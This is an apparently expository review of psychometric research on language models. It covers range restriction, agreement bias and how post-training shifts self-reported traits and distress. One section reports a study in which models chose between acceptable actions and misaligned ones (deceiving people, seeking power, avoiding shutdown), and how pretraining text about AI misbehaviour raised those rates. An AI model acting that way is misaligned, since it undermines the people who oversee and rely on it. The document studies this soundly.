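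Preference tuning is quite similar to hiring in one respect. Under the ideal formula for tuning, the possible replies stay the same and only their proportions change, much as selection changes the make-up of a workforce. But tuning selects for reward, which is only loosely related to any one trait, so it would restrict the range of that trait only indirectly.

Researchers can test a model again under other conditions, which employers can't do with rejected applicants. If persona prompts still produce a wide range of hostility, researchers can measure the relation between ratings and behaviour directly across that range. They can also compare regression slopes instead of correlations. A regression slope is the expected change in one variable for each extra point on the other, and Oh and colleagues point out that direct selection does not bias it. In the example, dropping the characters with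 extreme ratings leaves the slope unchanged, while squeezing the ratings doubles it. A changed slope is therefore a sign that tuning did more than narrow the range.

### Floor effects and rare behaviour

Scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, if the average answer is $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed

$$\sqrt{(m-1)(5-m)}$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible standard deviation is 2 when the average is 3, but only 0.87 when the average is 1.2 and 0.44 when it is 1.05. A lower average can therefore narrow the spread by itself, so a study that reports a shrinking spread for a disfavoured trait needs to report the average too.

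A floor effect also hides differences between models. Suppose a model's answer to "I get angry easily" is an underlying tendency rounded to the nearest point on the scale, with everything below 1 counted as 1. One model's tendency averages 0.5 and another's averages −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their average answers are 1.006 and 1.000, whereas two models the same distance apart in the middle of the scale would differ by a full point. Scores bunched this way are also badly skewed, which is another reason not to use the standard correction on them (*Skew and kurtosis distort range restriction adjustments*).

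A questionnaire with milder statements would help, since a model that denies getting angry easily might still admit to occasional irritation. Another approach is to leave self-ratings aside and count how often a behaviour occurs, but then the difficulty is sample size. To tell two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, we need about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers from each model. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies this to pairs of models in which one shows the behaviour twice as often as the other.

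| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5.7% and 11.4% | about 370 |
| 0.3% and 0.6% | about 7,800 |
| 0.075% and 0.15% | about 31,000 |

The lowest rate, 0.075%, is for anxious replies to the neutral question in the earlier exam example. For rare behaviours, the required sample is inversely proportional to the rate, because we need roughly 24 cases from one model and 47 from the other whatever the rate is. With 200 answers from each model, the chance that neither gives an anxious reply is 64%. A researcher could easily report that anxiety has disappeared from both models when one still gives anxious replies twice as often as the other.

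Seeing no cases in 200 answers rules out only rates above about 1.5%, which is twenty times the calmer model's true rate of 0.075%. Even that lower rate can matter in practice, because a million conversations would contain about 750 anxious replies.

A better prompt can reduce the number of answers needed to detect a change. In the exam example, asking the model to play a panicking student raised the rate to 5.7%, and at that rate 370 answers are enough to detect a doubling. However, the result then applies to models playing a panicking student and might not carry over to neutral questions.

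Multiple-choice questions are another way around this problem. Researchers who can see the probability a model assigns to each option can measure even a tiny chance of "strongly agree" without drawing any samples. They can't do the same for free conversation, because an anxious reply can take countless forms.

### Thirty-seven models as Lithuanian employees

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gives evidence of how narrow current models' answers are. It compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change, their engagement at work and their performance. Each model received the profiles of 100 of the employees, including details such as age, education, job and sector, and answered the questions in Lithuanian as each person in turn.

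The models' answers varied far less than the employees'. In the median model, the spread of answers to a question was 0.55 times the human spread on the performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on the engagement questionnaire. Each simulated employee also used less of the scale, with an average standard deviation of 0.79 points across all the questions, against 1.19 for a real employee. The models chose the midpoint more often than people did and the ends of the scale much less often, so this was not a floor effect.

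A model given only a person's profile should produce a somewhat narrower range of answers than real people do. If profiles account for a quarter of the variance in people's answers, the best predictions will have only half the standard deviation of the real answers. A model that always gave the best prediction would look range-restricted even if no training had discouraged extreme answers.

But these models did not predict employees' answers well either. For one statement, "I don't like changes", Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models respond 20 times for each of 30 employee profiles. Repeated answers for the same profile were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The average answers for different profiles had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the real employees' answers. These averages had almost no correlation with the same employees' answers (0.05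 on average). Most models relied heavily on one detail in the profile, how relevant the employee had found recent changes at work. This detail's correlation with disliking change was −0.72 in the models' answers but only −0.14 in the employees' answers.

The models differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of its 560 responses to this statement. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points of the scale, and its answers varied more across profiles than the real employees' did, but it assigned the extreme answers to the wrong people. So at least one tuned model can produce a wide spread of answers on at least one question, though a wide spread doesn't guarantee accuracy.

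The original prompt had already told the models to use the full scale and not to adjust their answers to look good. In a follow-up with six models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried two remedies:

| Prompt | Spread within a respondent | Answers at the ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 4% |
| With an instruction to vary like a real person | 0.99 | 10% |
| With the answers of three real employees | 0.81 | 4% |
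| Real employees | 1.19 | 27% |

The instruction closed nearly half of the gap in spread, but it hardly improved the overall match with human data and slightly increased the models' tendency to agree with statements. The examples made almost no difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the gap is structural and not a product of the prompt. That seems too strong a conclusion from two prompts and six models, especially since one of the prompts partly worked. None of the prompts described a person with extreme views, so the experiment doesn't show how far a stronger persona would have moved the answers.

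### Why the narrower answers were more consistent

One result looks impossible at first. If a restricted range lowers reliability, the models' questionnaires should have been less reliable than the employees'. Yet in 79% of the comparisons, the models' answers had higher internal consistency, by a median of 0.05. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured it with Cronbach's alpha, which for a scale of $k$ items is

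$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ and $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of the total score. When respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė write that alpha rose because the answers were less variable, but lower variability alone can't explain the rise. If every answer moves closer to the average by the same proportion, all the variances shrink by the same factor and alpha stays the same. If real differences shrink while error doesn't, alpha falls, as in the earlier example. For alpha to rise, the variation peculiar to single items has to shrink by a larger proportion than the variation the items share.

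On a six-item scale, about the average length in this study, an alpha of 0.80 corresponds to an average correlation between items of 0.40, and an alpha of 0.85 to one of 0.49. If alpha rises from 0.80 to 0.85 while each item's standard deviation halves, the shared variance falls to about 30% of its former level and the item-specific variance to about 21%. The models lost real differences between respondents, but they lost a larger share of the small inconsistencies that people show from one question to the next.

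A second explanation in the paper fits this better. A model may turn a profile into a single overall attitude, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every question that seems related. In line with this, 67% of the pairs of subscales were statistically indistinguishable in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the employees'. The models also saw all 68 questions in one prompt, so they could make each answer consistent with earlier ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė treat their explanation as a hypothesis, since they calculated these statistics only for the single-prompt version. Asking each question in a separate conversation would test it.

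High consistency is therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire measures a model well, and so is stability over time. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire, 23 of 31 models gave scores at least as stable as those of people who take such tests twice. The 23 included several models whose answers to "I don't like changes" were unrelated to the employees they were simulating.

Another of their tests shows how little these models resemble a selected group of employees. The researchers used each model's answers to fit an equation that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. If a model answered like employees selected for their attitudes and engagement, the equation should still work, because this kind of selection doesn't change regression slopes. An equation fitted to real employees explained 28% of the variance in other employees' performance.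 The 37 equations fitted to the models' answers did worse, on average, than predicting the same performance for everyone, although four matched the human equation. A range restriction formula would therefore correct for the wrong problem in most of these models.

### Models within the human range

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, had nine deployed models answer seven questionnaires as themselves rather than as simulated employees. Each model answered each questionnaire five times in Chinese and five times in English. They compared the models' Big Five scores with those of 603,322 people who had answered the same 50 items online.

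The models scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and intellect, and their scores varied less. The two distributions largely overlapped only on extraversion. Shao and colleagues describe the models as occupying "restricted, model-specific regions" of the human range. On the other questionnaires, most models scored low on dominance, moral disengagement (making excuses for wrongdoing) and sadistic impulse.

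The comparison of spreads needs some care, because the model scores come from repeated answers by nine models, while the human scores come from 600,000 different people. Scores from nine people tested ten times each would have been bunched together too. The shift in the averages is easier to interpret than the narrower spread.

A narrow region can still contain measurable differences. The nine models differed reliably on 19 of the 20 traits, and a classifier could identify a model from its answers more than 80% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This was possible because each model gave much the same answers on every run, so the error term in the reliability formula shrank along with the range.

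Missing answers restrict the range in a different way. The prompt allowed models to reply "N/A" to any item that had no stable equivalent for an AI. Shao and colleagues tried up to five times to get a usable answer to each item, but 13% of items still had none. The share was 27% for items on emotional stability but less than 4% for those on dominance or sadistic impulse. Each score was calculated from whichever items the model did answer. If those items average 4.5 out of 5 for emotional stability and 27% are missing, the complete score could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 4.6. The low sadism scores are based on nearly complete answers, so they are more reliable than the high scores for emotional stability.

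Shao and colleagues consider the models' shared profile consistent with instruction tuning, preference tuning and safety training. But neither they nor Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested base models, so neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning. The prompts may also have contributed to the narrow range. Shao and colleagues told the models to answer from their "usual stable tendencies" and not to role-play, which helps produce steady answers but is poorly suited to finding out how far those answers can move.

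## Models compared before and after tuning

The few studies that give a model the same test before and after tuning suggest that tuned models usually describe themselves as less neurotic, although post-training made one family of models more prone to distress. It is harder to tell whether tuning also narrows the range of answers, because a base model can give widely varying answers simply by misunderstanding the test.

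### Calmer and steadier self-descriptions

Han and colleagues made the broadest comparison of questionnaire answers. Their six pairs of models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Each model completed a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and stick to goals. The three system prompts had almost no content (an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions"), so the spread of answers reflects only the models' default self-descriptions.

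Neuroticism was an estimated one standard deviation lower in the tuned models. The estimate comes from an equation that predicts from a model's trait scores whether it has been tuned. The coefficient for neuroticism was −1.20, which means that a score one standard deviation higher goes with 70% lower odds that the model is tuned, if its other scores stay the same. If neuroticism were the only score in the equation, and both groups had bell-shaped scores of equal spread, that coefficient would correspond to a gap of 0.94 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval would correspond to gaps from about 0.4 to 1.2, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

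The spread of scores fell significantly for self-regulation and for every Big Five trait except agreeableness, but the size of the drop is unclear. The paper's introduction gives a drop of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60 to 66% across traits. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. Han and colleagues do not name the measure behind the smaller percentages or explain the discrepancy. They probably used two measures, since the 45.1% is for a single scale and so averaging over different traits can't fully explain the mismatch. If the smaller percentages are drops in the standard deviation, a few outliers could account for the difference, because they affect the standard deviation much more than the median absolute deviation.

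The exception, agreeableness, is the Big Five trait closest to hostility, and its questionnaire items cover behavior such as starting quarrels and being rude. Tuned models scored higher on it, but the difference in spread was not significant (p = .54). This doesn't prove that the spread stayed the same, but the study offers no support for the idea that tuning narrows the spread of hostility, even in self-descriptions.

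### Could the base models' spread be noise?

A base model that ignores the questions and picks numbers from 1 to 5 at random would average 3 on an eight-item neuroticism scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. If tuning taught the model to read the statements, it might then score about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its neuroticism score would have fallen by about one point and the spread by 40%, even though the base model never had a neurotic disposition or a range of dispositions.

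Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so Han and colleagues gave them a separate version of the prompt, which ended with "My rating is" for the model to complete. Some of the difference between the base and tuned models may come from that change in wording, which is a serious objection to the comparison.

Noise can be checked for, however, because purely random answers from the base models would give unrelated scores on different scales. Han and colleagues tested how well each Big Five trait predicts self-regulation, which in people tends to rise with conscientiousness and fall with neuroticism.

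| Trait | Narrower spread after tuning? | Link to self-regulation, base models | Link to self-regulation, tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Yes (p < .001) | None detected | −16.27 |
| Agreeableness | Not detected (p = .54) | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Conscientiousness | Yes (p = .006) | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Openness | Yes (p = .01) | None detected | 15.23 |
| Extraversion | Yes (p < .001) | None detected | 23.33 |

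The base models' answers were not pure noise, because their conscientiousness and agreeableness scores were linked to self-regulation much as they are in people. But their neuroticism scores had no detectable link to it, so noise could still explain the results for neuroticism, the trait that matters most here. If tuning mainly removed noise, we would expect less narrowing in the traits that the base models answered coherently. Agreeableness fits this pattern, as the only trait with no significant narrowing, but conscientiousness doesn't. The stronger links after tuning are hard to interpret, since a habit of giving the flattering answer to every question would also make the scales correlate.

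Other researchers have had similar trouble with base models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained one model on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Before any post-training, it scored higher on the Dark Triad than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. A model that guesses on TRAIT will choose a psychopathic action half the time. If a base model like this scores 10% after post-training, much of the drop could come from learning to understand the questions.

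Jeong (2026) used *MTI*, a system for profiling models by their behaviour, to compare the base and tuned versions of one Llama 3.1 model. Tuning shifted three of four broad tendencies: sensitivity to changes in wording and setting, compliance under pressure, and resistance to stress. It left the fourth, spontaneous sociability, about the same. The tuned model also showed differences between related behaviours that the base model lacked. These changes don't look like compression. Tuning may have given the model a more differentiated character, or the base model may have handled all the tasks too poorly for any differences to show. Jeong treats the finding as a hypothesis because it comes from only one pair of models.

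### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer test, which gives a model credit only for the kind of variety that people show. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. A model reads a transcript up to the point where the participant responds, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the participant's response. A model scores poorly if it guesses at random or is confident in the wrong answer.

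Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Binz and colleagues report the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations:

| Comparison with the base model | Average loss of fit to human responses (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 |
| Models trained to reason step by step | 0.14 |
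| Models trained to process images | 0.07 |
| Instruction-tuned models, by generation: Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they grew with each Qwen generation, even though the base models got better at predicting people. The result weakens the noise objection, at least outside personality questionnaires. If the base models' variety were mostly noise, they would not predict human responses better than the tuned models do.

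More extreme probabilities can't be the only reason tuned models predict people's choices less well than base models. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose option B. A base model that gives these options 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67 (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each person's choice). A tuned model that gives them 90% and 10% has a penalty of 0.98, although both models give A the higher probability and would guess right equally often. If tuning only sharpened the probabilities in this way, accuracy would not fall. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy did fall on the experiments with a fixed set of options, so tuning had changed which response the models gave the highest probability.

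The prompt format doesn't seem to explain the loss either. The main results come from plain transcripts, which might favour base models, but the instruction-tuned models did even worse when Binz and colleagues prompted them in the chat format they were trained on.

The tuned models became worse at matching human behaviour in general, which is different from losing the ability to express disfavoured traits. The match declined most in experiments on reasoning and language. Training that rewards correct answers would be expected to remove the biases and shortcuts found in human reasoning, whatever its effect on hostility. Further training does not always weaken the match. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on data from earlier experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on tasks it had never seen (d = 0.28).

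### Preference tuning compared with instruction tuning

Most of these comparisons cover post-training as a whole. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tried to separate the effect of preference tuning by comparing preference-tuned models with others, most of which had only been instruction-tuned. They studied conceptual diversity, which is how much people differ in the ideas they attach to a word.

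In one task, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people by varying the prompt or the randomness setting, and had each of them answer twice. They then compared two distances: the one between a simulated person's own two colours, and the typical one between different people's colours. If everyone draws on the same vague idea, the two distances are about equal, however much the answers vary. If people hold firm but different ideas, the distance between people is larger. The measure is the gap between the two distances:

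$$d_w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the perceived distance between colours, $s$ is a simulated person and $S$ is the number of simulated people. This formula handles noise more carefully than a plain measure of spread, because random answers increase both distances together. Some noise remains because the formula takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging.

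Preference tuning lowered the measure of colour diversity by about 0.5. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came close, with or without preference tuning, so most of the shortfall was evidently there before preference tuning began. A second task asked whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and posed similar questions about politicians. In that task, preference tuning lowered by 0.08 the estimated probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of a word. Both effects were statistically significant, but the Gemma models were an exception in some conditions.

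The pairs do not isolate preference tuning equally well. Tulu-DPO is the Tulu model with preference tuning added, but Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct were tuned separately from the same base model, on different instruction data. Murthy and colleagues had to exclude the study's only base model, Llama 2, because so many of its replies named no valid colour or option. They excluded Tulu from the colour task for the same reason, so instruction tuning doesn't guarantee usable answers. All the models had 7 billion parameters. Diversity in colour associations is also weak evidence about hostility.

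### Different pretraining, the same post-training

Tice and colleagues tested whether the same post-training makes different base models alike. They trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. Some versions had extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly in high-stakes situations. Others had documents in which AI systems consider doing so and decide against it. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of replies.

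The extra documents affected personality scores even before post-training. The models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than those trained on unfiltered text or on stories of bad behaviour. Big Five scores barely differed.

In their main test, Tice and colleagues described situations in which an AI could gain something by deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and had the model choose between one acceptable and one misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the prompt told the model it was an AI.

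| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Bad behaviour added at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour added at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Post-training cut the range across these models from 73 percentage points to 35. The two best-behaved models became somewhat worse, possibly because the post-training safety data dealt mainly with users misusing AI, not with misconduct by the AI itself. The model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a tendency may be easier to train away if a model has already learned it clearly.

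Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the noise objection also applies to some of the base models here, but it can't explain the rates of 0.9% and 73.5%. Those models clearly had different tendencies, and the same post-training narrowed the difference without erasing it. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

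A lower neuroticism score would mean more if the questionnaire predicted what models do. Han and colleagues tested this with twelve tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models played a card game that measures risk-taking, sorted words in a test of social bias, and rated their confidence in factual answers before and after reviewing them. As a test of sycophancy, they also judged moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them.

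Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That share was lowest for neuroticism, at 30% of its few significant links. It was somewhat higher for larger models, but clearly above chance for only one, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

Tuned models vary little in how they describe themselves, and this restricted range may partly explain the weak correlations. But a restricted range doesn't normally reverse a correlation, so it can't easily explain why so many of the significant ones were in the opposite direction from what was expected. The drop in self-reported neuroticism is therefore poor evidence that tuned models behave less neurotically. None of the tasks measured anxiety or hostility directly, so it remains unclear whether they do.

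Persona prompts also changed models' self-reports much more than their behaviour. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable or self-controlled, using three styles of prompt. The self-reports reliably predicted which persona a model had been given, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and 2.2 to 2.9 for self-regulation. Behaviour hardly changed, with coefficients of −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy under the agreeable persona and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking under the self-controlled one. Both personas were socially desirable, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can be made to act in a hostile or anxious way. Sycophancy is also a rather indirect sign of agreeableness, because a kind person can still disagree about a moral dilemma.

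Binz and colleagues tried personas on a different problem, predicting individuals. Before each transcript, they put a short interview giving details such as the participant's age, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores, where available. The effect on prediction ranged from slightly harmful (d = −0.02) to slightly helpful (d = 0.02). Base models gained as little as tuned ones, so tuning can't have caused the failure. The personal details may have been uninformative for many tasks, but they didn't help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. This suggests that the models made poor use of the information.

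### Distress in Gemma

Soligo and colleagues provoked the models rather than relying on self-reports. They set unsolvable puzzles or asked ordinary questions, then rejected every answer for up to eight turns. They collected 4,000 replies per model, and another language model rated each reply for frustration from 0 (none) to 10 (complete breakdown). A second judge re-scored 260 of the replies, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of the first judge's.

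After eight turns with an impossible puzzle, more than 70% of conversations with the largest Gemma model reached a score of 5 or higher. The rate was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The largest Gemma model's average score rose gradually, from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a single-question test could easily have missed the problem.

To find out where the distress came from, Soligo and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't take part in conversations reliably, so the researchers gave all the models the openings of 20 frustrated Gemma replies, reworded to disguise Gemma's style, and had them write the rest. This also removes much of the noise problem, because continuing a text is what a base model does.

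The base models behaved fairly similarly. When they continued emotional replies to ordinary questions, 14% of OLMo's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. Post-training then lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. From a neutral opening, tuned Gemma expressed high frustration 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base model. Tuned Qwen and OLMo never did. So post-training doesn't always suppress a disfavoured trait. Google has not published Gemma's intermediate stages, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage increased the frustration.

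Gemma's distress was also hard to remove with prompts. When Soligo and colleagues added reassuring messages to the puzzles, its average frustration score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still showed high frustration. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies didn't help, and a version that imitated an enthusiastic teacher made the distress slightly worse. The fine-tuned models wrote much longer replies, which may have given them more room to express emotion.

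Imitation had failed, but DPO nearly eliminated highly frustrated replies. The rejected replies in the training pairs were surprisingly mild, with two-thirds scoring only 3, and all of them came from number puzzles. The improvement still extended to ordinary questions and to much more extreme outbursts. In a separate test, an AI auditor spent up to 20 turns trying to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration without using role-play. The DPO-trained model's scores fell to about the level of Llama and Qwen models, though they stayed above OLMo's.

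A reply can score low on this frustration scale and still express self-reproach. One "calm" reply in the training data, which scored 0, includes the line "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The tuning trained Gemma to stop having outbursts but may have left a good deal of apologetic anxiety in place.

Soligo and colleagues also looked inside the network for signs that the training had only hidden the model's distress. They first restricted the training to some of the network's layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. Changing only layers 30 to 35, in the middle, worked nearly as well as changing all of them, while changing only the layers from 40 onwards did not. If the training had only blocked emotional words just before output, changes to the late layers should have been enough.

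In the second check, Soligo and colleagues used the activations in each layer to estimate how strongly the model was leaning towards about 1,200 emotion words. Both versions of Gemma read the same frustrated replies. Negative emotions peaked at 1.5 standard deviations above their usual level in the original model and at 0.5 in the tuned one. This is some evidence of a weaker internal signal, but the method measures a tendency to produce emotional words, which is close to what the training discouraged. It could miss a state that the model had learned to express in other ways or not at all. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the only reference point is the sentiment of the text.

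The treated model did as well as the original on EmoBench, a test of understanding and reasoning about emotions. It had evidently retained information about what distress is, though it had become much less likely to show distress.

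## What questionnaires measure in tuned models

A respondent may get a low anxiety score because it is rarely anxious, or because it tends to pick low numbers, denies having any feelings, or chooses whichever answer looks best. A better-designed questionnaire can rule out some of these other explanations, but not all.

### Agreement bias

Some respondents agree with statements regardless of content, which psychologists call agreement bias or acquiescence, and others habitually disagree. Test designers can detect either habit by including reverse-worded items, such as "I seldom feel blue" in a test of neuroticism. The table shows how four respondents might rate two neuroticism items from 1 to 5.

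| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Score from the first item | Score from both items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Calm | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Disagrees with everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On the first item alone, the respondent who disagrees with everything scores the same as the calm one. With both items, the habit of disagreeing cancels out, and that respondent scores 3, the midpoint of the scale.

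Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a method. They write a respondent's average answer to the forward-worded items, $F$, and to the reverse-worded items, $R$, as

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

where $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ is the bias and $m$ is the midpoint. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. We can therefore recover both:

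$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

A model that averages 1.5 on the forward items and 3.5 on the reverse ones has a trait score of 2 and a bias of −0.5.

The same equations give the distortion in an ordinary questionnaire score. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-worded, the score equals $\theta + (1-2p)\,b$, so the bias $b$ cancels when half the items are reverse-worded. A checklist that contains only symptoms, such as the Beck Anxiety Inventory, has no reverse-worded items. Its score therefore includes the full bias, and a model that tends to choose low numbers will look healthy.

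### Bias and trait in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 tuned models, presenting each item in a fresh conversation. Ten of the models were proprietary, and the other 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

The correlation $\rho$ between $F$ and $R$ will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high $F$ will have a low $R$, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under the equations above, bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, its share was 9 to 16% in people and 81 to 90% in models. Five models answered every item with the same number,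 but excluding them lowered the share for neuroticism only to about 80%.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones. Their typical bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large as people's on openness and extraversion, and was between those two levels on neuroticism.

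Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are largely artefacts of measurement. This is well supported for differences between models, but less so for the average level of a trait. On their neuroticism scale, 27 of the 60 items are reverse-worded, so a full point of agreement bias moves the score by only 0.1 points and can't by itself produce a low score. The 56 models clustered near the midpoint of each trait, as respondents do when the wording of the items makes little difference to their answers. These profiles are less flattering than those Shao and colleagues found in nine deployed models, perhaps because half of Meyer and colleagues' open models were quite small.

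The high share of bias also has two possible causes, more bias or less variance in the trait, because it is a ratio. Suppose bias contributes a variance of 0.04 and the trait contributes 0.36, so that bias accounts for 10% of the total. If tuning pushed every model towards the same trait level and cut the trait variance to 0.01, the share would rise to 80% without any increase in bias. The open models clearly have more bias than people do, so this can't be the whole explanation. But small differences in the trait could account for a good part of the result, especially among the proprietary models. The finding is therefore compatible with tuned models having become alike in their traits, but it can't confirm this because the study included no base models.

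The researchers doubt that post-training caused the bias. A model trained to please users should lean towards agreement, but many of these models leaned towards disagreement. Only a comparison with base models could settle the question.

Agreement bias can also inflate a questionnaire's internal consistency. Across 29 instruments, made up of the five Big Five scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking, the models' consistency fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-worded items rose, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when few or no items were reverse-worded, which psychologists would normally consider very good, but consistency fell to about zero when the items were balanced.

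The tasks had the same problem as the questionnaires. In a choice between two lotteries, a model may prefer whichever option is labeled "B". If B is always the riskier lottery, the model will appear to seek risk. Replacing self-descriptions with choices therefore helps only if researchers vary which label the riskier option gets.

However, reverse-worded items do not correct for flattering answers. A model that always gives the most attractive answer will disagree with items about worrying and agree with items about staying calm, as a calm model would. The equations treat both answers as signs of a low level of the trait.

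### "I am calm" or "I do not have feelings"

A model's answers to anxiety questions may also depend on whether it is willing to claim feelings at all. Plisiecki and colleagues found signs of this when they applied principal component analysis to their 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires. The method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first combination accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next for only 12.0%. Thirty-two of the questionnaires, including tests of empathy, mindfulness and difficulty controlling emotions, correlated with the first combination at more than 0.50 in either direction.

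To interpret the component, the researchers asked three psychology interns to rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Among other things, the interns rated how much inner experience a person would claim by agreeing with an item, and how socially desirable agreement would be. The researchers could compare these ratings with the models' answers for 289 items. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) and less with socially desirable ones (−0.41). Each coefficient takes the other ratings into account.

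Another result suggests that the component relates to inner experience. The models' answers differed less when they answered as a typical human, a role in which they could describe feelings without claiming them as their own. A score based on the items where their answers became more similar had a correlation of 0.86 with the component.

The ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation between items, so much about the component remains unclear. Agreement bias could explain some of the rest, since a tendency to choose high numbers also makes questionnaires correlate with one another.

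Anxiety items combine both properties, because agreeing with "I often feel tense" means claiming an inner state and admitting something undesirable. A model low on the component is therefore likely to deny it, and the denial may mean "I do not have feelings" rather than "I am calm". Asking about pleasant feelings as well would help separate the two. A calm respondent should deny feeling tense and agree that it often feels cheerful, while a model that disclaims all feelings should deny both. This test doesn't identify a model that is merely presenting itself well, since such a model would answer like a calm one.

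A model that denies feeling either tense or relaxed would look biased towards low numbers in Meyer and colleagues' equations. So some of the bias they measured in personality questionnaires may be a consistent position on whether the model has feelings. The many missing answers on emotional stability in Shao and colleagues' study are consistent with this explanation. But it can't account for all of the bias, which was even larger on the instruments about risk, where feelings matter less.

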